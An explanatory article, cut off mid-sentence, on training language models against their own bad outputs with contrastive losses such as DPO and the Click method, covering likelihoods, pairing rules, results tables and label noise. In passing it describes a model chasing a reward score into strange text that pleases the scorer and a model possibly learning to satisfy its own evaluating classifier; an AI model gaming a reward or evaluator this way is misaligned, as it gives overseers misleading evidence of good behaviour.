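# Training a language model against its own bad outputs with contrastive losses

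## What the method does and why ordinary fine-tuning is not enough

Given a prompt, a language model computes the probability of each possible next word, samples one, and repeats. Contrastive training on a model's own bad outputs is a way to make the model produce some kind of unwanted text less often, such as insults, a phrase repeated across many stories, or wrong answers in arithmetic. A developer samples outputs from the model, labels the unwanted ones, pairs each one with an acceptable output to the same prompt, and trains the model to make the unwanted output less probable relative to the acceptable one. The technique goes back to 2019 work on chatbots and text continuation, and the best-known version, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), dates from 2023.

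### The probability of a whole output

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens already written, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose someone types "I think I made a mistake", and one possible reply is "You are stupid". Treat each word as one token, and leave out the special token that marks the end of a reply:

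| Token | Probability, given what comes before | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| You | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| are | 0.8 | −0.223 |
| stupid | 0.1 | −2.303 |
| Whole reply | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04 | −3.219 |

Out of a hundred replies to this prompt, about four would be the insult. Real replies run to hundreds of tokens, and a product of hundreds of fractions is too small to compute with comfortably, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The total is the sequence log-likelihood, in units called nats:

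$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before that one.

Suppose the third token is instead "forgiven", with probability 0.3. "You are forgiven" then has probability 0.12 and log-likelihood −2.120, which exceeds the insult's log-likelihood by a margin of 1.099 nats. Because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, this margin means that the kind reply is three times as likely as the insult. A margin of 4.6 would make it about a hundred times as likely.

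Perplexity is computed from the same numbers. It is $e$ raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token. For the insult this gives $e^{3.219/3}$, or about 2.9, as if the model had been choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens at each step. Two different measurements are called perplexity, and they are easy to confuse. The first is the perplexity of human text under the trained model, which rises if training has damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The second is the perplexity of the trained model's own output under another model. *DExperts* (2021), a study of less toxic text generation, used the second to measure fluency, with a larger model as the scorer. Perplexity measures only how predictable a text is, so repetitive text can score very low, even though lower is commonly read as better.

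### What imitation leaves out

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind, the examples are good outputs, and the loss (the number that training minimizes) is their negative log-likelihood. The obvious way to make a rude model polite is to fine-tune it on polite text.

Ordinary fine-tuning does put some downward pressure on the probability of the rude text. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the right token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) shows that the update lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. If the right token after "You are" is neither "stupid" nor "kind", the same rule lowers both. The update also acts only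 at positions that occur in the training texts, but a model writing freely soon reaches sentences that no training text contains.

The whole bad output can even become more likely. Suppose training on "You are forgiven" raises "You" from 0.5 to 0.7, "are" from 0.8 to 0.9 and "forgiven" from 0.3 to 0.4, while "stupid" falls from 0.1 to 0.09. The probability of "You are stupid" rises from 0.04 to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.09, or about 0.057. The margin also grows, from 1.10 to 1.49 nats, so a wider margin does not by itself make the insult less likely.

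In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on a dataset of paired chatbot replies, using only the reply in each pair that people had preferred. They also tracked the log-probability of the dispreferred replies, which the model never trained on. The log-probabilities of both kinds of reply rose together, and the dispreferred replies sometimes ended up more probable. Some rise is expected, since a model that learns to write dialogue assigns higher probability to all dialogue, but the two kinds of reply stayed too close in probability. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which contains no penalty for the dispreferred reply.

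Imitation also teaches a model little about how its own outputs compare with one another. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) had the summarisation model BART write several summaries of each news article, then took the best and the worst by word overlap with a human summary. BART gave the better summary the higher probability 54.8% of the time. Word overlap is a rough measure of quality, so some of the misses may be due to the measure, but the result is still close to chance. The shortfall is clearer for toxicity. In *CLICK* (Zheng, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a chatbot fine-tuned only on non-toxic conversations still had a 0.45 chance of giving at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts at a prompt, on a test set built to provoke such replies.

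Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a more careful form of imitation that starts from the model's own outputs. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes it, the developer samples several answers to each mathematics question and trains the model on those that reach the correct result. The good examples are therefore closer to what the model would write anyway. The wrong answers take as much compute to generate, but they get a weight of zero and do not affect training.

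*RIFT* (2026) starts from the idea of giving bad outputs a negative weight. It multiplies each output's log-likelihood by a reward, so a positive reward raises the likelihood and a negative one lowers it. Training is hard to keep stable because the loss has no lower bound. Each time the probability of a bad output halves, its log-likelihood falls by another 0.69 nats. The loss also doesn't specify what the model should write instead. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) give these two properties as the reason why the theory of lowering likelihoods is much less developed than the theory of raising them.

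### The cycle in outline

A contrastive loss brings in a second output for comparison. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines it as a loss computed from the comparison between examples and not from each example independently. The undesired output is the negative, and the acceptable output to the same prompt is the positive; much of the literature calls them "rejected" and "chosen". The work then goes round in a loop:

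1. The developer gives the model a set of prompts and samples several outputs to each.
2. A label function decides which outputs are undesired. It can be a trained classifier, a fixed rule, a test with a known answer, another model acting as judge, or a person.
3. Each negative gets a positive to the same prompt, often another sample from the same batch.
4. Training widens the margin between the two. Usually the loss has a further part that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.
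5. The developer samples again, on prompts that played no part in training, counts the bad outputs, and checks that the model still writes fluently and can do what it could do before.
6. If too many remain, the loop starts over with outputs from the changed model. Plenty of published methods stop after one round.

The developer decides which outputs count as undesired, and this choice affects the work involved. Toxic replies, for example, are often a small minority of a model's samples, so the developer first has to find enough of them to train on.

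Stock phrases are the reverse case, because they are among the model's most probable outputs. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) counted words in 2,000 stories by the open model Gemma-3-12B and found the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as in human text. Removing such a probable word takes large changes to the model's probabilities, which can damage its other outputs. Repetition is a similar problem. In experiments by Welleck and colleagues, 43% of the word sequences in a model's continuations were repeats when it always chose the most probable token, compared with 0.5% in human text.

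Training against wrong answers can also lower the probability of text that is mostly correct, because a faulty solution to a math problem may match a correct one except for a single digit.

### Self-generated, on-policy and off-policy

A self-generated negative is a bad output sampled from the model being trained, or from the checkpoint (the saved version) at which training starts, so it is something the model does write. A bad output from a person or a different model may be something this model would hardly ever produce.

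The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which an agent acts. A language model's policy is its distribution over outputs. An output is on-policy if it comes from the current model and off-policy if it comes from an older version or another model. Lambert notes that work on preferences uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include samples from the starting checkpoint. Strictly, those samples become off-policy after the first training step, so a negative can be generated by the model itself and still be off-policy.

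### Where the method comes from

The general idea is older than today's language models. Welleck and colleagues trace it to methods such as the structured perceptron of 2002, which raise a model's score for true examples and lower it for false ones, often ones the model itself has produced. In neural text generation, it began with He and Glass (2019), *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*. They searched for inputs that made a trained dialogue model likely to give malicious replies, identified replies it gave too often, such as "I don't know", and trained directly against both. They had to mix in ordinary likelihood training to preserve the model's original quality. Later that year, Welleck and colleagues published unlikelihood training, which penalised single tokens. In one version, the model continued a passage, and the loss then lowered the probability of each token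 in a phrase that the continuation repeated. The negatives already came from the model's own output, but neither method compared a bad output with a good one.

Researchers applied that comparison of whole outputs to text generation on a larger scale in 2022. Liu and colleagues trained a summariser to rank its own candidate summaries by quality, and Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, did much the same for summaries, questions and answers. Both needed a reference text to score the candidates. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues replaced the reference text with a label function, which made the approach usable for tasks like detoxification that have no single right output. That year, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started instead from reinforcement learning and derived a contrastive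 loss as a simpler substitute for it.

### Filtering and reinforcement learning

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and intervene when it generates text. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) tests a filter that passes finished outputs through a separate toxicity classifier. *DExperts* uses additional models to alter the next-token probabilities at each step. Paech and colleagues built a sampler that backs up whenever a banned phrase appears and tries another word. It removed every phrase on their list without harming the writing, but it cut generation speed by 69% to 96% and has to run for as long as the model is in use. Training avoids both problems because it is done once and produces an ordinary model that needs no extra machinery.

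The line between contrastive training and reinforcement learning is thinner. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, which turns human comparisons into a score for any output. The language model then generates new outputs throughout training, and updates favour those that score well. Low-scoring outputs lose probability here too. But a model that chases a score alone can drift into strange text that happens to please the scorer, so developers keep a reference model, a frozen copy from before this training, and charge for distance from it. For an output $y$ to a prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise becomes

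$$r(x,y) - \beta\,\bigl[\log P(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets the price. If training has raised an output's log-likelihood from −3.2 to −2.2, that output costs $\beta$ times one nat. Averaged over the model's own outputs, the bracket is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and the whole charge is the KL penalty. It is heaviest where the model now often writes things that the reference model would almost never have written.

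Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO can pursue this same objective with labelled pairs alone, without a separate reward model or new samples during training. DPO measures the margin between two replies relative to the reference model. If the kind reply's log-probability was 1.1 nats higher than the insult's before training and is 2.1 nats higher now, the relative margin is 1.0. Lambert, reviewing comparisons of the two approaches, puts DPO and its relatives "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, but still recommends that most practitioners start with them because they are much simpler to run.

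## One complete training run, step by step

Click, the method that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023, is a useful worked example because they took it through the whole cycle, including a second round. The example is now dated. They trained BlenderBot, a chatbot with 365 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and for two other tasks they used versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Developers now mostly work with models of several billion parameters or more, and DPO has become a common choice of loss. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect what a model was trained on, lists DPO, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the typical methods for refining a model after its initial training.

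The main task was to stop BlenderBot from giving toxic replies.

### Prompts and samples

The prompts came from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a dataset introduced in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) built it by paying people to goad chatbots into unsafe replies. Annotators marked each message as safe or offensive. Click used 34,637 training examples, each pairing a conversation so far, which serves as the prompt, with the bot's next reply. The examples with non-toxic replies became ordinary fine-tuning data, and the conversations from all the examples became prompts for sampling.

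Zheng and colleagues' table of the dataset seems to have swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels. It lists 26,396 of the training replies as toxic and 8,241 as non-toxic. For the test set, it lists 1,064 toxic bot replies, which is more than the 944 offensive messages Xu and colleagues count there from bots and people together. With the labels exchanged, about 24% of the training replies are toxic.

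BlenderBot wrote 20 replies to each prompt, or nearly 700,000 in all, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced this way of sampling to avoid two kinds of bad text. A model that always looks for the most probable continuation gets stuck in loops. If it samples from its full distribution, the text becomes incoherent, which they blame on the tail of the distribution: tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but that together come up too often. Nucleus sampling cuts off the tail. At each position it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold $p$, and divides by the total so that they sum to one again:

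$$P'(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in V^{(p)}} P(v \mid x, y_{<t})} & \text{if } y_t \in V^{(p)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $V^{(p)}$ is the nucleus, the set of tokens kept. Suppose that after "You are" a model gives "right" a probability of 0.35, "forgiven" 0.30, "kind" 0.17 and "stupid" 0.10, and spreads the remaining 0.08 over thousands of other words. With $p = 0.9$, the first three words total only 0.82, so the nucleus also includes "stupid", which brings the total to 0.92. Dividing by that total raises the probability of drawing "stupid" from 0.10 to about 0.109. With $p = 0.8$, the nucleus would stop at "kind", and the model could not choose "stupid". The threshold therefore affects which bad outputs a developer can collect.

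### Labels

The label function was a 125-million-parameter classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on the dataset's own annotations. It reads the conversation and the reply, then decides whether the reply is toxic. They used only this yes-or-no decision, not the underlying score, because they expected that training towards the exact score would pass on more of the classifier's biases. The classifier labelled about 5 of BlenderBot's 20 replies to a training prompt as toxic.

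The classifier agreed with the human annotations on only 82.1% of test messages. Zheng and colleagues warn that it may overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority group. A harmless reply that mentions one would then become a negative, and training would make such replies rarer. An offensive reply that the classifier misses can become a positive.

### Pairing

Click chooses a positive for each negative by the likelihood that the starting model gives to each sample. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the rule with six samples, ranked from most to least likely:

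| Rank | Label | Paired with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | none |
| 2 | Negative | 4 |
| 3 | Negative | 4 |
| 4 | Positive | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | Negative | 6 |
| 6 | Positive | 5 |

For each negative, the rule looks at the positives that are less likely than it and takes the most likely of those. Negative 2 has positives 4 and 6 below it, so it gets 4. Negative 3 also gets 4, since one positive can serve several negatives. Only positive 6 lies below negative 5. As a formula, with $\mathcal{Y}^+$ the set of positives for the prompt and $y^-$ the negative:

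$$y^+ = \underset{y \,\in\, \mathcal{Y}^+,\; P(y \mid x) \,<\, P(y^- \mid x)}{\arg\max} \; P(y \mid x)$$

Positive 1 is left out because the model already prefers it to every negative. According to Zheng and colleagues, widening that lead is unnecessary and might make the model overfit to the reply. They prefer positive 4 to positive 6 as a partner for negative 2 because likelihood partly reflects how fluent and coherent a text is, so a very unlikely positive may be badly written. Training the model to prefer a clumsy reply to a fluent insult would teach it to favor less fluent text as well as less toxic text. Raising the probability of a clumsy reply also works against the ordinary language-model training that runs alongside.

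The paper misstates the case in which the rule finds no partner. It says to take the least likely positive if all the positives have *lower* likelihoods than the negative, but in that case the formula works normally and selects the most likely positive. The formula fails only when all the positives have *higher* likelihoods, because then no candidate lies below the negative. The least likely positive should then become the partner, since it is closest to the negative, which fits the aim of the rule. If the six samples had lacked number 6, negative 5 would have been paired with positive 4.

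To save computing time, Zheng and colleagues kept at most five pairs per prompt.

### The loss

Click's loss has two parts. One is the ordinary negative log-likelihood of the non-toxic replies in the dataset. The other is a hinge loss on the pairs, which falls in a straight line as the margin grows and then stays at zero:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log P(y \mid x)}_{\text{language modelling}} + \;\alpha\, \underbrace{\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma + \log P(y^- \mid x) - \log P(y^+ \mid x)\bigr)}_{\text{hinge}}$$

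Each part is an average over its own set of examples. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5 for detoxification, and the target margin $\gamma$ was 20 nats.

Suppose a toxic reply starts with a log-likelihood of −18 and its positive partner with −21. The pairing rule usually produces pairs like this, in which the model gives the toxic reply the higher likelihood. The hinge is 20 − 18 + 21 = 23, which adds 11.5 to the loss after weighting. If training lowers the toxic reply to −35 and raises its partner to −19, the hinge falls to 4. Once the positive reply leads by 20 nats, making it about 485 million times as likely as the toxic one, the hinge is zero and the pair no longer affects training. Until then, the gradient with respect to the two log-likelihoods has the same size regardless of the margin.

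A difference of twenty nats is less extreme than it sounds because the log-likelihood is summed over the whole reply. A 20-token reply can reach it with an average difference of one nat per token, or with a large difference at one or two words. Zheng and colleagues see this freedom in where the difference falls as an advantage over unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of every token in a bad output. The language-modelling part of the loss is there to preserve the model's ability to write. Click has no reference model or KL penalty.

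BlenderBot generated all the sampled replies before training began, so they were off-policy after the first step. Training made two passes over the data and took about 30 minutes on a single GPU.

### Fewer toxic replies

For the test, each model generated 25 replies to each held-out conversation, again with nucleus sampling at 0.9. The toxicity score is the share of conversations with at least one toxic reply among the 25. A larger version of BlenderBot computed the perplexity of the replies. Diversity is the number of distinct word pairs in the replies, divided by their length.

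| Method | At least one toxic reply in 25 | Perplexity of replies | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic text | 0.450 | 5.23 | 0.40 |
| Unlikelihood training | 0.453 | 6.32 | 0.42 |
| Cringe | 0.437 | 9.06 | 0.42 |
| DExperts | 0.303 | 8.92 | 0.40 |
| GeDi | 0.187 | 7.10 | 0.14 |
| Director | 0.164 | 7.93 | 0.26 |
| Click | 0.084 | 6.48 | 0.49 |

Cringe is a contrastive loss that works token by token. GeDi and Director, like DExperts, change the next-token probabilities while the model is writing.

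The toxicity score is strict, since a single toxic reply out of 25 counts as a failure. If every conversation carried the same risk, a score of 0.450 would mean that about 2.4% of individual replies were toxic, and 0.084 would mean about 0.35%. The true averages are probably higher, because toxic replies tend to cluster on the most provocative prompts.

Click clearly did better than ordinary fine-tuning, though its perplexity was somewhat higher. The comparison with unlikelihood training is harder to interpret because that run appears to have used toxic examples from the dataset, while Click used ones generated by BlenderBot. The two runs may therefore differ in their negative examples as well as their loss.

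The score is also partly circular because the same classifier labelled the training samples and evaluated the final replies. If it systematically misses some kind of insult, neither the training nor the test would reveal it.

Zheng and colleagues therefore asked people as well. Three paid annotators compared one reply from Click with one from another method, for each of 100 conversations. The remaining votes in each row were ties:

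| Click compared with | Click less toxic | Other method less toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Cringe | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| DExperts | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| GeDi | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Director | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Annotators agreed with the classifier that Click was less toxic than unlikelihood training, but they saw almost no difference between Click and Director, although the classifier's score for Director was twice as high. Part of the reason may be that annotators saw one reply per conversation while the classifier saw 25, so they had little chance of seeing rare failures. Click may also have learned to satisfy this particular classifier. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations. Agreement between annotators was only fair (a kappa of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). In all five comparisons, they rated the two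 models about equal in fluency and relevance.

The sample replies give a further reason for caution. Asked whether Jews should be exempt from war crime laws, the Click model proposed talking about social policy instead. The wording is a stock reply from Xu and colleagues, whose safety system changed the subject to a random topic whenever it detected offensive language. The same formula appears in the dataset's conversations, so a model can learn it by imitation. It counts as non-toxic, and its predictability keeps perplexity low. Click used it in one of the four published sample conversations, while GeDi used it in all four, which would explain GeDi's low diversity. Xu and colleagues point out that a bot that evades every question is inoffensive but far from engaging.

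### Sentiment and repetition

In a second task, GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) had to continue negative openings in a positive tone and positive openings in a negative tone. The weight was 0.1 and the target margin was 15 nats. A sentiment classifier judged 85.8% of Click's continuations of negative openings to be positive, versus 43.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on positive sentences and 36.4% for DExperts. People also preferred Click to DExperts on this measure, by 0.46 to 0.20.

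The classifier recorded a change in sentiment, and the published samples suggest that the model produced it by changing its subject matter. The training sentences came from film reviews, and all four sample continuations in the positive direction drift into films or performances. For example, an opening about a man identified in a photo lineup continues with "his first performance in the role".

The third task was repetition, with the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and text from Wikipedia. Here the label function was a formula. It takes the percentage of repeated two-word, three-word and four-word sequences in a text and computes

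$$\text{Div}(y) = \prod_{n=2}^{4}\left(1 - \frac{\text{Rep-}n(y)}{100}\right)$$

where $\text{Rep-}n$ is the percentage for sequences of $n$ words. If 10% of the pairs, 5% of the triples and 2% of the fours are repeats, the score is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.84. Any output at or below 0.75 counted as a negative. About 5% of human-written passages fall below that line.

To get enough repetitive text, Zheng and colleagues sampled three continuations at a threshold of 0.5, four at 0.7 and five at 0.9. A low threshold keeps only the most probable tokens, which makes repetition more common. They kept up to three pairs per prompt and set the weight to 0.3 and the target margin to 15. In the test, the model always chose the most probable token, the setting in which repetition is worst.

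| | Ordinary training | Unlikelihood training | Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity of generated text | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Repeated three-word sequences | 65.2% | 13.4% | 7.4% |
| Perplexity of human text | 24.23 | 28.57 | 31.80 |
| Next token predicted correctly | 39.6% | 38.4% | 38.8% |

Click also made the model worse at predicting human text. Perplexity rose from 24.23 to 31.80, an increase in loss of about 0.27 nats per token. Zheng and colleagues think the model now spreads its probability over more next tokens as a side effect of avoiding repetition. The small drop in correct predictions fits that explanation, because the right token is still the top choice almost as often as before.

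Overall, people preferred Click's text to text from unlikelihood training, by 0.39 to 0.25. Click's text was less repetitive but could still be nonsensical. One sample about a pop song included the phrase "lead single panics when the song's battery dies".

### How much the pairing rule matters

Zheng and colleagues repeated all three tasks with other ways of choosing the positive. "Random" takes any positive, "random lower" takes any that is less likely than the negative, and "lowest" takes the least likely positive.

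| Choice of positive | Toxicity score | Perplexity of replies | Positive continuations | Perplexity of continuations | Diversity (repetition task) | Perplexity of human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click's rule | 0.084 | 6.48 | 85.8% | 57.4 | 0.72 | 31.80 |
| Random | 0.105 | 6.48 | 84.0% | 82.2 | 0.43 | 29.40 |
| Random lower | 0.105 | 6.87 | 83.8% | 74.0 | 0.39 | 28.48 |
| Lowest | 0.200 | 7.37 | 80.6% | 109.0 | 0.25 | 25.62 |

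The "lowest" rule was the worst at removing the unwanted behaviour in every task, as expected from the argument about badly written positives. It also gave the least predictable text in the first two tasks. Click's advantage over a random choice was less consistent. In detoxification the advantage was small and perplexity was the same. In the sentiment task the two rules steered about equally well, but Click's text was much more predictable to the scoring model. The pairing rule made the largest difference in the repetition task, where it raised diversity from 0.43 to 0.72, but the perplexity of human text also rose.

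### Pushing harder

A developer can strengthen the training by raising the weight or the target margin. In the detoxification task, raising either one lowered toxicity and slightly increased perplexity. Zheng and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 and a margin of 20, the highest values they tried, so stronger settings might have removed more toxic replies but reduced fluency further. Increasing the number of pairs per prompt from one to five generally did not reduce toxicity further, but it did lower perplexity. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the extra positives were mostly replies to which the model already assigned high probability, so training on more of them made its text more predictable.

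They also ran a second round, starting from the model produced by the first. The toxicity score fell from 0.084 to 0.056, while perplexity rose from 6.48 to 7.71 and diversity fell from 0.49 to 0.47. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the first round had raised perplexity by 1.25 and lowered the toxicity score by 0.366. The second raised perplexity by almost as much, 1.23, but lowered the toxicity score by only 0.028. Whether the second round is worthwhile depends on how bad a single toxic reply would be.

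### The same cycle in newer models

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, ran a similar detoxification on four chat models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. As it writes, the model checks its text against its own list of warning signs, then judges the whole sentence and rewrites it if it finds it toxic. Training uses DPO instead of the hinge loss, with the original sentence as the negative and the rewrite as the positive. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 33.7% to 8.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Perspective API, an outside toxicity scorer, rated the outputs, so this test avoids Click's problem of using the same classifier to label outputs and to evaluate them. The effect on fluency was uneven, with perplexity rising from 1.85 to 4.44 for the larger Llama and falling from 5.38 to 4.84 for the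 smaller one.

Some developers now sample replies throughout training instead of once at the start. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on Mistral's 3- to 14-billion-parameter models, describes a version of DPO in which the current model generates two replies to each prompt and a reward model compares them. A reply that gets stuck in an endless loop automatically counts as the worse one.

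## Labelling and sampling the bad outputs

A program can easily recognise a reply stuck in a loop. Most faults are harder to define, so a developer has to pick a label function knowing that it will make mistakes. The common ones go wrong in different ways:

| Label function | How it decides | Acceptable output it may flag | Bad output it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| String rule | Looks for listed words or patterns | A quotation containing a listed word | A synonym or an odd spelling |
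| Classifier | Applies what it learned from labelled examples | Harmless text that resembles toxic examples | Hostility in polite words |
| Unit test or answer checker | Runs the code, or compares the final answer with a known one | A right answer in an unexpected format | A bug that no test covers, or a lucky answer |
| Reward-model threshold | Flags any output that scores below a cut-off | A clumsy or off-topic reply | A fluent harmful reply |
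| Model judge | Prompts a language model with a description of the fault | A short or hesitant answer | A long, confident, wrong answer |

String rules take little compute, and when one fails the developer can see why. But they need care with spelling. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of bad tokens, mostly swear words, in a small experiment described below. Eight of the entries are forms of a single word, because a capital letter, a different ending or a leading space makes a different token.

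Unit tests and answer checkers are usually the most dependable way to label code and mathematics outputs, since they test the result and ignore the style. But a checker that tests only the final answer will pass a solution in which two errors cancel out. That solution can then be used as a positive example, and training will make its faulty reasoning more likely.

A reward model gives each output a score, so the developer has to choose a cut-off below which outputs count as bad. Zhao and colleagues chose theirs by reading samples. One of their reward models gave scores from about −7 to 7, nearly all between −5 and 5, and they counted only outputs below −5 as bad. They accepted that this would miss some bad outputs, because a higher cut-off would have caught many replies that were merely nonsensical or irrelevant. The best cut-off for training may differ from the best one for measurement.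 In a side experiment, penalising every output below −3 reduced outputs below −5 more than penalising only those below −5. (The paper prints these numbers without their minus signs.) Zhao and colleagues suspect that what the model learns from mildly bad outputs carries over to very bad ones.

Model judges are the most flexible labelling method because the developer can describe the fault in ordinary language. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) lists the biases of such judges among the causes of wrong preference labels, along with surface features such as length and confident wording. If a judge tends to fault short replies, training against the outputs it labels as bad will make replies longer.

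### Toxicity classifiers and minority groups

Toxicity classifiers rely heavily on individual words. According to *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), they overestimate the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man" and of text in African American English. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all of a model's outputs, but in 4.1% of those that Perspective API rated as more likely toxic than not. One of the researchers read 50 randomly chosen continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% to be toxic and the rest to be unclear.

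The problem got worse once the model was less toxic. After training on text filtered for toxicity, 30.2% of the flagged outputs contained the word "gay", and the figure for "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. Part of the reason may be that false flags make up a larger share of all flags when toxic outputs are rarer. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 2% of outputs are toxic, about 65% of its flags are correct. If training reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, only 8% are correct. A second round of training with the same classifier could therefore use mostly harmless outputs as negatives.

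*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxified models became worse at predicting text in general, and disproportionately worse on African American English and text that mentions minorities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Contrastive training should be vulnerable to the same problem when harmless mentions of minorities end up among the negatives, though these studies predate DPO and newer classifiers may be less biased.

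### What a wrong label does to a pair

A pair contains two labels, and either can be wrong. If 20% of the flagged outputs are actually harmless, 5% of the unflagged ones are bad, and the errors are independent, then 76% of the pairs are correct. In 19% both outputs are harmless, in 4% both are bad, and in 1% the labels are swapped.

Most experiments on label noise train on a preference dataset in which the positive and the negative have been swapped in a random share of pairs. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a method for noisy preferences, describes such random flips as the standard assumption. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly fell from 63.6% with no swapped labels to 55.2% with 40% swapped, apparently for plain DPO. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

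*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found that performance falls faster as label noise increases. At noise rates below 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but fell below half when the labels were completely random. Training can tolerate a moderate amount of random noise because the correct pairs outnumber the swapped ones.

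A developer who knows the swap rate $\varepsilon$ can correct for it. Let $\ell(a,b)$ be the loss when $a$ is treated as the positive and $b$ as the negative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y^+, y^-) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\ell(y^-, y^+)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

A pair is in the right order with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and swapped with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging the formula over both cases cancels the wrong-order terms and leaves the loss on clean labels, because its coefficient, $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$, equals the denominator, $1-2\varepsilon$. The denominator is zero at 50% noise, where the labels contain no information. According to the guide, most real annotation noise is between 5% and 20%. However, the formula assumes a single known rate for every pair, and a toxicity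 classifier makes more errors on some subjects than on others.

Cho and colleagues instead estimate the reliability of each pair during training. After a warm-up with plain DPO, their method compares the pair's current margin with a running average. It treats a margin far above the average as evidence that the label is right, and one far below it as evidence that the label is reversed, in which case the loss pushes the other way. For pairs near the average, the loss discourages a large margin in either direction. The method blends these three treatments rather than assigning each pair to only one.

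Cho and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, comparing each trained model with one trained by plain DPO on clean labels. Their model won 66.9% of comparisons with 5% of the pairs swapped and 61.9% with 30% swapped. Dr.DPO, the method proposed in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, fell from 51.3% to 33.8%. Each model answered only 80 questions, once each, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the two methods is large. Cho and colleagues also replaced up to 30% of the pairs with ties, in which both outputs had the same score. As the share of ties rose, their lead over plain DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. Ties therefore seem to do real harm, which matters because false positives and false negatives mostly produce ties.

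Graded labels are another way to express uncertainty. Unlike Click's yes-or-no labels, they can record that one output is, say, 70% likely to be better. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested GDPO, a version of DPO that uses graded labels. With 10% of labels flipped, GDPO won 84.3% of comparisons with the model PaLM 2-L, and ordinary DPO won 83.0%. With 30% flipped, they won 81.1% and 79.6%. Both methods lost a little over three points, so graded labels improved the results without making training much more resistant to noise. cDPO, another loss that uses graded labels, did about ten points worse than either.

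All of these experiments inject random errors, which push the model in many unrelated directions, whereas a biased label function pushes it repeatedly in the same direction. *Impact of Preference Noise* compared three types of noise and found no significant difference at equal rates, but an overall win rate can stay high while a model learns to avoid a particular subject. Cho and colleagues' method might not help either, because it uses the model's own margin as evidence, and biased labels look correct by that measure once the model has learned the classifier's bias.

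### Temperature and diverse beam search

Besides the nucleus threshold, the main sampling setting that affects which faults a developer can collect is temperature. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales so that the total is one:

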